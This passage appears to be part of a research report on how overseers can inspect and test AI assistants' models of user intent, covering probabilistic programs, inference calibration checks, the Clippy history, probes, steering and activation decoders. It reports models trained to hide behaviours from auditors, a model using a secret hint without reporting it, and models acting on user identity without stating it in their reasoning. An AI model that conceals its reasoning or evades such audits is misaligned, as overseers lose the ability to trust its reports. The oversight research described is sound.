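The overseer can check whether the assistant acts on its intent estimate by recalculating its choice from the recorded probabilities. In the earlier example with two red doors, the goal was the blue gem with probability 0.66, and Door 3 had the lower expected cost. If the log shows that the robot opened Door 2, something other than the intent estimate influenced it. A match is weaker evidence, since the robot might have opened Door 3 for some other reason. A better test is to overwrite the estimate in a copy of the system. With the same costs, Door 2 becomes the better choice once the probability of the blue gem passes 0.93, so a robot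 that uses its estimate should switch to Door 2 when the overseer sets that probability to 0.95.

### A language that rejects mind-reading

These checks are easier if the program is short and its parts correspond to recognisable ideas about people. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, introduced memo partly because programmers find it confusing to write models of thinking about thinking. In memo, the core of the file-copying program looks like this:

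```
@memo
def backup_probability(beta):
    assistant: thinks[
        user: chooses(g in Goal, wpp=prior(g)),
        user: chooses(a in Action, wpp=exp(-beta * cost(g, a)))
    ]
    assistant: observes_that [user.a == {Action.COPY}]
    return assistant[Pr[user.g == {Goal.BACK_UP}]]
```

`wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to". The `thinks` block contains the assistant's model of the user, who first picks a goal and then an action by the Boltzmann formula. The assistant then sees the user copy a file, and the last line returns the probability it assigns to the goal "back up", which is 0.89 with the earlier costs and β = 1. Two other common words in memo programs are `knows`, which gives an agent the true value of something, and `wants`, which names a future state that the agent's choices can aim at.

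Because every choice belongs to a named agent, memo can detect when one agent uses information it could not have. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. She should weigh each bar by how likely he is to be there. If the programmer forgets this step, the simulated Zoe goes wherever Ali is. WebPPL, the older language, runs this faulty program and reports a nearly 100 per cent chance that they meet, although the right answer is 25 per cent if there are four bars and Ali likes them equally. memo stops with an error message instead. Chandra and colleagues note that even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* describes a related bug called mind control, in which one simulated agent directly sets another's behaviour.

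Excluding these errors is useful in an assistant, because a program with one of them might model the user as already knowing the assistant's private plans. The assistant would then mistake an action the user took without that knowledge for a deliberate signal.

memo contains no facts about the situations it models, such as files, bars or mazes. The programmer supplies the goals, actions, priors and costs in ordinary Python code, and memo does not check them. In one demonstration by Chandra and colleagues, a language model wrote a memo program to work out which University of California campus a traveller was heading for. The model made up a table of 27 numbers rating driving, trains and planes for each of nine campuses, and the program would also have run with different numbers.

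It may not catch simpler mistakes either. One of the article's printed listings passes a jump's angle, force and the presence of a wall, in that order, to a Python function that expects the wall first and the angle last. The mistake may be only in the printed version, but memo's rules about minds don't cover the order of a Python function's inputs.

### What the visible code leaves out

According to PyPI's *memo* page, a planner for someone who cannot see their whole situation takes 15 lines in *memo*, compared with 200 lines of hand-optimised code. Chandra and colleagues report that models combining psychology with physics are typically thousands of lines long and mix the two kinds of reasoning together. An overseer can read 15 lines in a few minutes, but would need days to read a few thousand and might still miss something.

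But shorter programs leave more to software that the overseer doesn't see. memo's compiler turns the 15 lines into calculations, and people who write in memo can't access the compiler's internal data. This is tolerable if many people use the same compiler, because they are more likely to notice its faults. The main routine of CLIPS also fits into ten lines of pseudocode, but one line calls the planner and another calls the code that queries a language model.

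Short code can also be read only by people with the right training. Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner's *Building computational models of social cognition in memo* lists what a builder of such models needs to know, including decision theory, game theory, probability theory, planning algorithms, probabilistic programming and unwritten "folk wisdom" about common bugs. The paper offers memo as a way to lower this barrier. Even with memo, most users would need an expert to audit their assistant.

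The numbers in the log may also be inaccurate, because CLIPS only estimates how many steps it takes to reach a gem. Its planner searches outwards from the current situation for a limited time and refines its estimates as the game goes on. The Boltzmann formula magnifies errors in these estimates. At β = 1, an action's weight falls by a factor of 7.4 if the planner overestimates the route that starts with that action by two steps. An overseer who finds an estimate of 12 steps in the log cannot tell whether a longer search would have found a route of 10.

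CLIPS uses the same cost estimates to infer the goal and to choose its own action, so if the overseer recalculates the choice from the logged costs, the result will match the assistant's choice even when the costs are wrong. To find the mistake, the overseer has to rerun the planner with a larger search budget and see whether the costs change.

### Errors of code, inference and model

An intent estimate can be wrong because the code differs from what its programmer meant, because the inference miscalculates what the code implies, or because the model doesn't fit the user. In the file-copying example, the program should give "back up" a probability of 0.89 after one copy. Here is how each kind of error could affect it:

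- **Code.** The programmer leaves out the minus sign in exp(−β × cost), so simulated users prefer expensive actions. The program runs normally and returns 0.03.
- **Inference.** The code is right, but the assistant simulates ten users instead of ten thousand to save time. In more than six cases out of ten, none of the simulated users who copy a file will want free space, and the assistant will report that it is certain of "back up".
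- **Model.** The code and the inference are both right, but the user is copying the file for a colleague, a goal missing from the program.

Code errors in probabilistic programs are hard to notice. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) points out that an ordinary mistake can produce "a quietly wrong posterior with a plausible mean" without crashing the program. Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with the right answer, but the correct posterior is often unknown. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and the paper reports no known earlier work that solves it for probabilistic programs. Statisticians have many ways of checking their models, but these are mostly informal and done by hand.

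Randomness makes testing harder still. *ProbTest* (2025) observes that testers tend to run a probabilistic program an arbitrary number of times and hope that any bug shows up. If a fault appears in one run out of a hundred, 50 runs will miss it 60 per cent of the time. ProbTest, an add-on for a common Python testing tool, replaces this guesswork with tests that have statistical guarantees.

An overseer can easily find many code errors by running the program forwards and looking at the users it simulates. If the formula is missing its minus sign, for example, simulated users who want a backup spend 94 per cent of their actions deleting files. An overseer would notice this at once, even if they couldn't read the formula.

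### Testing the inference

*Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) notes that a program with no bugs in the usual sense can still give poor results, and that finding out why currently takes deep knowledge of the system. It presents a debugger that lets programmers watch the results develop while inference is running. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) is a more systematic method, introduced in its current form by Talts, Betancourt and colleagues in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It works because the tester knows the truth about simulated users.

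Suppose an assistant has to estimate β, the user's reliability, from their actions. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw a value of β from the prior.
2. Simulate a user with this β and record what they do.
3. Give the actions, but not the true β, to the inference program, and draw 99 values from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true value.
5. Repeat all this many times and plot the counts.

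If the inference is right, the true value is like one more draw from the posterior, so every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. If the counts pile up at both ends, the program's posteriors are too narrow, so the assistant is overconfident. If they pile up in the middle, its posteriors are too wide. If they slope to one side, its estimates are consistently too high or too low.

Talts and colleagues explain why one simulated user is not enough to test a program. A simulated user who wants free space will still copy a file 9 per cent of the time. When that happens, a correct program gives "back up" a probability of 0.89 and looks wrong, while a broken program that always answers 0.5 looks better. An overseer can tell the two programs apart only by looking at the pattern of their answers over many simulated users.

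Even that pattern can mislead if the tester compares only the unknown quantities. An assistant that ignores the user and always returns its prior passes the test, because its answers are right on average. To catch this, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, also compared how probable the observed data are under the true values and under values drawn from the program's answer. Here, the data are the user's actions and the values are goals. If the assistant ignores the user, the true goal will tend to make the actions more probable than a drawn goal does. In the file-copying example, the true goal would beat a single draw in 66 per cent of runs, with ties split evenly, compared with 50 per cent for a correct program. Modrák and colleagues also broke ties at random, so the test works for separate options such as goals as well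 as for continuous quantities such as β.

SBC compares a simulator with an inference program. A failure doesn't show which one is wrong, and the test can pass when both contain the same mistake. In a probabilistic programming language, the same code normally defines both, so the missing minus sign would affect them equally and the counts would look correct. To catch the error with SBC, someone has to write a second simulator independently.

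The test also takes a lot of computation and can miss problems that affect only a few people. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that the test requires running the inference many times, and that Bayesian inference is calibrated only on average over the prior. If one user in a thousand has a goal that the assistant handles badly, the plot will barely change. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that checks whether inference works for the data actually observed, so an overseer could use it to examine one user's session. One of the paper's case studies used amortised inference, in which a trained neural network replaces the slow calculation.

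Another way to examine a particular session is to compare the assistant's fast method with a slow one that the overseer trusts. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2017), in *AIDE*, measure how far apart two such methods are. For a list of goals, with p the probability from one method and q from the other, their measure is:

divergence = sum over all goals of (p − q) × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two methods agree, and it grows quickly if one gives almost no probability to a goal that the other finds reasonably likely. If the trusted method gives "back up" a probability of 0.89 and the fast one gives it 0.98, the divergence is 0.16. If the fast one gives it 0.999, the divergence is 0.52.

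Methods such as sequential Monte Carlo have no formula for how often they return each answer. Calculating this exactly would mean adding up every combination of random choices they might make along the way. AIDE estimates these frequencies by taking an answer and working out which internal choices could have led to it. On average it overestimates a method's error, which is safer for an overseer than underestimating it. In one experiment, the correct posterior had two peaks and the method being tested had missed one. By a standard measure, the method seemed almost correct, but AIDE detected the error. In an assistant, a missing peak could be a goal that it had wrongly dropped.

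AIDE works well for sequential Monte Carlo, the method in SIPS, but it was not yet practical for another common family, Markov chain Monte Carlo. It also requires a trustworthy slow method. For small problems, an overseer can enumerate every hypothesis, as CLIPS does. *memo* always works this way, so the notes on its GitHub page restrict it to finite sets of hypotheses and recommend a different language for sequential Monte Carlo. But where developers need approximate methods, the overseer has no exact answer to compare with. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka doubt that nearly exact inference is feasible for most interesting models, and they suggest first building trust in the slow method on simulated data.

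Approximation also makes it harder to check the assistant's reasons. With 100 equally weighted samples, an intent estimate of 0.89 varies by about 0.03 from run to run. If the overseer removes an observation and the estimate moves by 0.02, the change may be due to chance. To find out, the overseer can repeat each run several times or use more samples.

### Testing the model against real behaviour

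None of these methods can show that real people behave like the simulated ones. Talts and colleagues say that SBC checks only the computation, and they recommend posterior predictive checks for the model's assumptions. In such a check, the overseer lets the program infer goals from real behaviour, simulates new behaviour from those goals, and compares the simulated behaviour with the real behaviour.

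Suppose a real user makes seven copies and three deletions. With its original costs, the file-copying program gives "back up" a probability of 0.94. The overseer then simulates many sessions of ten actions, 94 per cent of them from users who want a backup and the rest from users who want free space. Fewer than one in 10,000 contains seven copies and three deletions, so neither goal makes this behaviour likely, despite the high probability of "back up". The overseer can tell from this check that the program is missing an explanation for the behaviour, but not what that explanation is. The user may, for example, be archiving files by copying them to another drive and deleting the originals.

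A posterior predictive check finds only the mismatches the overseer thinks to look for. If the overseer had compared only the number of copies, seven out of ten would have looked normal for someone making backups. The check is also lenient, because it tests the program on the same behaviour the program used to infer the goal. A stricter check would test the program's predictions on sessions it has not yet processed.

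Some errors cannot be detected from the user's behaviour. A user who copies files for a colleague may do exactly what someone making backups would do, so an overseer could carry out every check and test described here without finding that the assistant had inferred the wrong goal. To discover the real goal, the assistant needs other evidence, such as an email to the colleague or the user's answer to a question.

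## Have people who could inspect a user model caught its errors?

An overseer who can read a user model may still miss its errors. The best-known relevant case is the Microsoft Office Assistant, the animated paperclip known as Clippy, which grew out of an explicit probabilistic model of what software users want.

### Lumière and the paperclip

*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a model from a Microsoft research project that began in 1993. The model infers what help a user needs from their background, their actions and any question they type. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. A Bayesian network is simpler than a probabilistic program, with a fixed set of variables and no planner, but software can likewise use it to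 infer goals from behaviour.

One small network estimates whether a user would welcome help. Users who would welcome it are more likely to pause or search through several menus, but people also pause because something unrelated distracts them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of users would welcome help at a given moment and a fifth, independently, are distracted. Users in either state pause with probability 0.8, and everyone else with probability 0.1. A pause then raises the probability that the user would welcome help from 0.20 to 0.45. If the model leaves out distraction, the same pause raises it to 0.67. An overseer can check the diagram to see whether the model includes distraction, but only if they think of distraction as a possible cause.

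To find out which clues matter, the researchers asked people to do tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would offer advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but didn't know the task. The experts could work out users' goals, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure. When the experts guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had been right and gave more advice of the same kind.

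The maze robot makes a similar mistake when it counts its own waiting as evidence. Users act differently after receiving advice, and a program that ignores this could become increasingly certain of a wrong goal. The experts' experience is also a warning about human oversight, because they watched the user live and still mistook their own errors for successes. With practice they became more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

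The researchers built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. Experts supplied many of its probabilities and set how quickly old evidence should count for less. Excel reported only events such as mouse clicks and opened menus, so the researchers wrote a small language for combining these into more meaningful events, such as "menu surfing". Someone who inspected only the network would miss a mistake in how the events were combined.

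While someone worked, the researchers could watch a bar chart of the probabilities change. The user saw a list of suggested help topics, with the most probable first. The prototype also estimated the probability that the user wanted help right now, and opened a small window when it passed a threshold, which users could adjust with a slider. If they ignored the window, it closed with an apology. Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often the inferences were right, so we can't tell from their account how many errors people caught by watching the bars.

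Much of this was missing from the assistant that Microsoft released in Office 97:

| Part of the system | Excel prototype | Office 97 Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | about 40 problems | up to thousands per application |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of events over time | a few simple, recent actions |
| User's expertise | tracked between sessions | ignored |
| Typed questions | combined with evidence from actions | analysed separately |
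| Unrequested help | offered when the user probably wants it | triggered by simple rules |

The last row matters most for the assistant's reputation. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the Bayesian inference in Office 97 ran only when users asked for help. The Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to show unrequested tips. Horvitz's group worried when it heard about this plan because it expected the tips to distract people.

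People who could inspect a user model have caught its errors. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) quoted users who called Microsoft's paperclip assistant "obnoxious" and "pesky", and reported that its periodic tips were essentially random. According to The Economist's *Son of paperclip* (2001), Horvitz had written a Bayesian method for deciding when the paperclip should appear, but Microsoft considered it too cautious and replaced it with a cruder one that made the paperclip appear more often.

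Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, disputes this explanation. He writes in Hardcore Software's *Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that the artificial intelligence approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. People also disliked the paperclip for reasons unrelated to inference. Swartz found in *Why People Hate the Paperclip* that such a character's label, appearance and manners all affect how people respond to it.

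The paperclip's failure is therefore poor evidence against Bayesian models of users, because the unrequested interruptions, which people complained about most, weren't based on one. It also doesn't show that Lumière's method of timing interruptions works, since Office users never got to try it.

The paperclip does show that people can read a rule and still misjudge it. When someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the assistant offered to help write a letter. Sinofsky considers this the decisive mistake. The rule was simple, and its designers thought it was acceptable because Word already displayed a tip in the same situation. They also tested the assistant in several countries and often heard praise for it. Someone who types "Dear" and a name probably is writing a letter, so an overseer who checked only the inferred goal would have found nothing wrong. The rule failed because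 it didn't account for whether the writer wanted help.

### When to wait, ask or act

Horvitz's next assistant dealt with this problem explicitly. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, which read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule a meeting or see their calendar. It could then wait, ask the user or go ahead. LookOut used the same kind of rule as CLIPS, but picked the option with the highest expected value instead of the lowest expected cost. The values run from 0 to 1, and the ones below are invented:

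| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| wait | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should wait if p is below 0.33, ask if p is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act if p is above 0.78. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, if the user is concentrating on something else and the value of an unwanted question falls to 0.4, LookOut should not ask until p reaches 0.5.

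Users could edit the values or set the two thresholds directly. They could also run LookOut in a manual mode, where it displayed a red tick whenever it would have acted. If they pointed at the icon, it showed a summary of what it would have done. This is a sensible way to look for errors because users can compare the assistant's proposed actions with what they want before giving it any control.

The estimate of p was harder to examine. It came from a text classifier that LookOut's developers trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier linked features of the text to a probability but didn't represent why someone would want a meeting. Horvitz presents LookOut as a design and doesn't report whether users chose good thresholds or noticed bad estimates.

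### Students and teachers who can see the model

Designers of tutoring software have more experience showing people a model of themselves. Tutoring programs estimate what a student knows, and an open learner model lets the student or a teacher see this estimate. In the 1990s, Judy Kay and colleagues explored "scrutable" models that students could examine and, to a limited extent, edit. Another system, Mr. Collins, let language learners negotiate with the software over its model of them. Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018) argue that this research is a good starting point for making other AI systems interpretable.

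Some of these models are Bayesian networks. Diego Zapata-Rivera and Jim Greer created ViSMod, a tool that lets students and teachers view, explore and change such a network. *Open Student Modeling Research and its Connections to Educational Assessment* (Zapata-Rivera, 2020) describes a study in which eight teachers used ViSMod with a second tool that showed the evidence behind each estimate. If the software rated a student's ability to calculate a slope as low, the student could claim it was medium and add supporting evidence. The tool worked out the strength of each argument from the credibility, relevance and quality of its evidence.

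The teachers found the display useful for identifying strengths and weaknesses and for planning lessons. Some didn't accept a student's claim until they had seen more evidence. The teachers preferred levels such as "high" and "low" to numbers. They had little time for each student, so they suggested that the software alert them to cases that needed attention. Someone overseeing an AI assistant with thousands of users would have even less time for each user. The study used prepared scenarios, a questionnaire and discussions, so it shows that teachers could work with the model, but not how many of its errors they would have found.

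Other studies measured what students learned. In one that Zapata-Rivera describes, 149 learners of English used one of three versions of a program for an hour. In one version, students taught an animated character, and the knowledge it displayed was an estimate of their own. These students improved more than those who did ordinary test practice, but the versions differed in several ways, so the visible model may not have caused the improvement. Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the display better. They showed students their own confidence next to the software's estimate of their performance, and found that students, especially low achievers, became better at judging what they knew.

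In that study, the visible model corrected the students. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* proposes that learners also help correct the model, by negotiating with the software to keep its estimates accurate, particularly when it combines data from several sources.

People may be better at catching errors about their goals than about their knowledge. A student can wrongly believe they understand slopes, but someone copying a file for a colleague usually knows they aren't making a backup. If the assistant displays "back up: 0.89", they can correct it in seconds. They would have much more trouble correcting the value of β or the penalty for a deletion, and a mistake in either could affect every later inference.

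### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The most direct evidence on whether transparency helps people catch errors comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds the results.

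Some people saw the formula, including the $350,000 it adds for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed both versions to give the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

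In the first experiment, each person practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would catch the model's errors. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model's formula added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone would want.

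People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood how it worked. But seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model's inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms. They stayed closer to that price than people who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, where following the model would have been wise, people who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version.

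Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the set-up to find out why:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people who saw the formula worse at correcting the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original version | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

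They think the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Without the formula, people were more likely to notice the unusual number of bathrooms, and many wrongly assumed that the model had taken it into account. People who understood the formula could also predict its high price, which may then have influenced their own estimate. A short message pointing out the unusual combination removed the disadvantage.

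A log from an assistant such as CLIPS contains far more numbers than this formula, so overload is a real danger. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight features and their weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The same remedies should also work for an assistant's log. An overseer could read the user's actions and write down a guess about the goal before looking at the assistant's probabilities. Software could run posterior predictive checks on every session and flag any session that fits none of the goals, such as the one with seven copies and three deletions.

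Plain language doesn't guarantee that people understand a model either. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 online workers scored a language model's responses against written objectives, using a scoring guide and examples. Across 400 judgments, their scores correlated at only 0.497 with those given by a language model. An overseer could read "prefers to leave the work to the robot" in a user model and expect different behaviour from what the program predicts.

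### Trained auditors

The apartment experiments tested laypeople who were estimating prices, whereas an auditor looks for faults and has more training and time. In the same paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did look for faults, because they needed apartments that the model would price badly. They saw from the formula that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they made up an apartment with three. They note that this sort of debugging would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. Transparency therefore helped them find errors, even though it hindered the laypeople who were estimating prices. However, the researchers had chosen the model themselves, and it was far simpler than a program that plans routes through a maze.

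Newer research tests auditors more systematically through auditing games, in which researchers hide a behaviour in an AI model and measure which tools help an auditor find it. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 language models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. The auditor, an AI agent, did best with black-box tools, which examine only a model's responses. The most effective of these used other language models to write varied prompts. White-box tools, which examine the network's internal workings, sometimes helped. But some tools that performed well in separate tests did not make the agent more successful, so an auditor may have useful information and fail to use it.

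These results are weak evidence about readable programs, because white-box tools for language models have to interpret activations, which nobody designed to be read. The hidden behaviours are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that developers implant them with narrow extra training, that results can depend heavily on the implanting method, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will also find natural ones.

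None of these experiments gave an auditor, human or AI, a probabilistic program of a user's goals. An auditing game could do so with few resources. Researchers could plant faults, such as a reversed sign, an incorrect cost or a missing goal, in copies of the file assistant. One group of auditors would get the program and its log, and another would get only a record of what the user and the assistant did. If the first group found more faults in the same time, that would be direct evidence that readable user models help. The missing goal would be the hardest test, since the program would contain no incorrect line for the auditors to find.

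## What can an overseer learn about intent from an end-to-end learned assistant?

An end-to-end learned assistant has no variable that holds the user's goal, but an overseer can still look for an intent estimate in four places. Researchers can try to read one from the network's activations. The assistant may keep a written profile of its user, or mention what the user wants in its visible reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Developers can also build a network that must compute its predictions from named beliefs and desires.

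### Reading a user model from activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the user from the numbers inside a network. Suppose the file assistant were a language model. To build a probe for its user's goal, an overseer would go through these steps:

1. Collect chats with users who want a backup and users who want to free space, and label each chat with the goal.
2. Run the assistant on every chat and record its activations at one layer, a list h of several thousand numbers.
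3. Find a weight for each of these numbers, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups of chats.
4. Test the weights on chats that played no part in step 3.

The probe's output is then:

probability of "back up" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. If they add up to 2.1, the probe returns 0.89. The file-copying program also gave 0.89 after one copy, but that was the assistant's own estimate. The probe's figure only measures how closely the activations resemble those from the backup chats, and the assistant may not use that resemblance.

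Steering tests whether it does. While the assistant is working, the overseer adds a multiple of the weights to its activations:

new h = h + α × w

A negative α pushes the activations towards "free space". If the assistant then starts to propose deletions, this direction influences its behaviour. The overseer should also push the activations by the same amount in random directions, because any large disturbance can change the output.

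TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard from 2024, uses both techniques. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and showed the results to the user. If the user changed a value, the dashboard steered the model towards it. In a small user study, people liked seeing how the model had classified them and felt more in control. The display also helped them expose biased answers.

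The probes were very accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a classifier could do about as well without looking inside the model, using only short sequences of words and letters from the same chats.

| Attribute | TalkTuner's reading probe | TalkTuner's steering probe | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
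| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The chats came from language models playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was easy to spot in the text. Some of the clues came from the writing style of one of those models, GPT-3.5. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's chats and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent. Garg notes that the chatbot may still have a user model, but the probes' accuracy cannot establish that it does. The evidence from steering is separate. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports directions of this kind in several open chatbots.

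Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, probed six models for whether a person who shares their work wants praise or criticism, which is closer to intent than age or education. Each message had two versions that ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differed only in the sentence before them. Kwon tested each probe on phrasings that were not in its training data. The probes were right every time in all six, while a classifier that used only the words was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the sender only implied the wish, for instance by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother, the probes were right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the classifier.

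Kwon's messages follow templates, and probes that work on artificial text can fail on real conversations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations.

Holmov and colleagues therefore took their labels from the model itself. They gave it a real conversation and multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not been given the conversation, adjusting the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers thus summarize what the model needs to answer questions about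 its user, whether or not those answers are true.

One of the questions was whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. The summary's position on the scale from benign to adversarial predicted with 88 per cent accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request. When the researchers edited the summary towards "benign", the model refused the same requests less often. So this model contains a crude estimate of the user's intent, which affects whether it refuses.

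The scale's label is less reliable than it looks because the directions for "benign", "trusts AI", "tolerates errors" and "conversational" were nearly the same. An overseer who reads "benign intent" may be seeing a measure of how pleasant the user seems in general. Editing one attribute also tended to change others, whereas changing one cost in the file-copying program leaves the other costs unchanged.

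### Asking open questions about activations

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so someone has to think of "sending a file to a colleague" before a probe can find it. The ten-line program had the same gap. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, has tried to close it. Its paper *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder, a model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about the user in words. One concern behind the work was that an assistant might infer that its user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. The decoder did better than asking the assistant directly. It also predicted how the assistant would behave after the researchers made targeted changes to the assistant's internal workings, which suggests that the decoder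 had picked up something the assistant uses.

A decoder is itself a large network, so its answers could come from its own guesses about people. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that restricts what the decoder can draw on by passing all the information through a small set of active concepts. The system still identified user attributes accurately, and it showed when a model had used a secret hint without reporting it.

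Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a method that needs no questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to turn activations into a paragraph of text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. For this to work, the text has to carry most of the information in the activations. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

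This method helped catch a real error in a user model that no one had listed beforehand as a possible fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker kept recurring in the text the researchers extracted. They checked the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

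Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found plainly false claims about the conversation in the extracted text, such as a mention of a particular king when the original text had only named his dynasty. They trust the general theme more than the details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words. That is good enough for finding leads, but it would be risky for an overseer who has to know a detail such as whether the user wants a file copied or moved.

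None of these methods explains how the model reached its conclusion about the user, though researchers have begun to trace this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines the neurons involved when a user mentions lifting heavy weights and the model then has to fill in "gender" in an imaginary encyclopedia entry about them. This set-up forces the model to put its conclusion into a single word, which real assistants rarely do.

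### Written profiles

Some assistants keep notes about their users in plain language. The notes are much easier to read than activations, and the user can often correct them.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025), co-written by Eric Horvitz of the Lumière project, describes the most ambitious version. The system observes what someone does on a computer, for example through screenshots, and writes statements about what the person knows, prefers and is working on. It gives each statement a confidence score and revises the statements as new evidence comes in. When people judged statements about themselves, they rated 76 per cent of them as accurate, including all of those with the highest score, so the scores help indicate which statements are accurate.

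Such a profile can contain goals that nobody listed in advance, like getting a file to a colleague who is waiting for it. But its confidence scores aren't a posterior. The statements aren't mutually exclusive, so "is making backups" and "is clearing space" can both score high. A language model writes the scores, so an overseer who doubts one can look at the evidence behind it but has no calculation to repeat.

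It is also hard to predict from a user's profile how the assistant will treat them. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, a programming assistant that includes the user's email address in the model's input and can store facts about the user in memory files. They wrote short memory files for 280 people, mostly a name and an affiliation or job, and gave the assistant the same tasks for each. In one task, made up of requests that might or might not be harmful, Claude Sonnet 5 was suspicious of one prominent AI researcher 7.3 percentage points less often than of ordinary users, and of another 14 points more often.

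Nothing in those files mentions trust. The model linked the names to what it had learned in training, and an overseer who read the whole file would have missed this. To find it, Zhong and colleagues had to swap the profiles and compare behaviour over many trials. The average effects for well-known AI figures were small, around one or two points on most measures, but they came mostly from a few people.

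### Visible reasoning

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often includes a guess about what the user wants and what the assistant should therefore do. If an overseer sees that guess before the assistant acts, it is the easiest estimate of intent to obtain.

An assistant can act on an inference without writing it down, so an overseer who reads its reasoning can miss the inference. Zhong and colleagues searched 14,066 trials for any mention that the model recognised its user and found one in 0.84 per cent, though they could read only summaries of these models' reasoning. They also tested 24 models on a user with the identity of one well-known researcher. Older models often mentioned recognising the user, GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent, although their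 behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.

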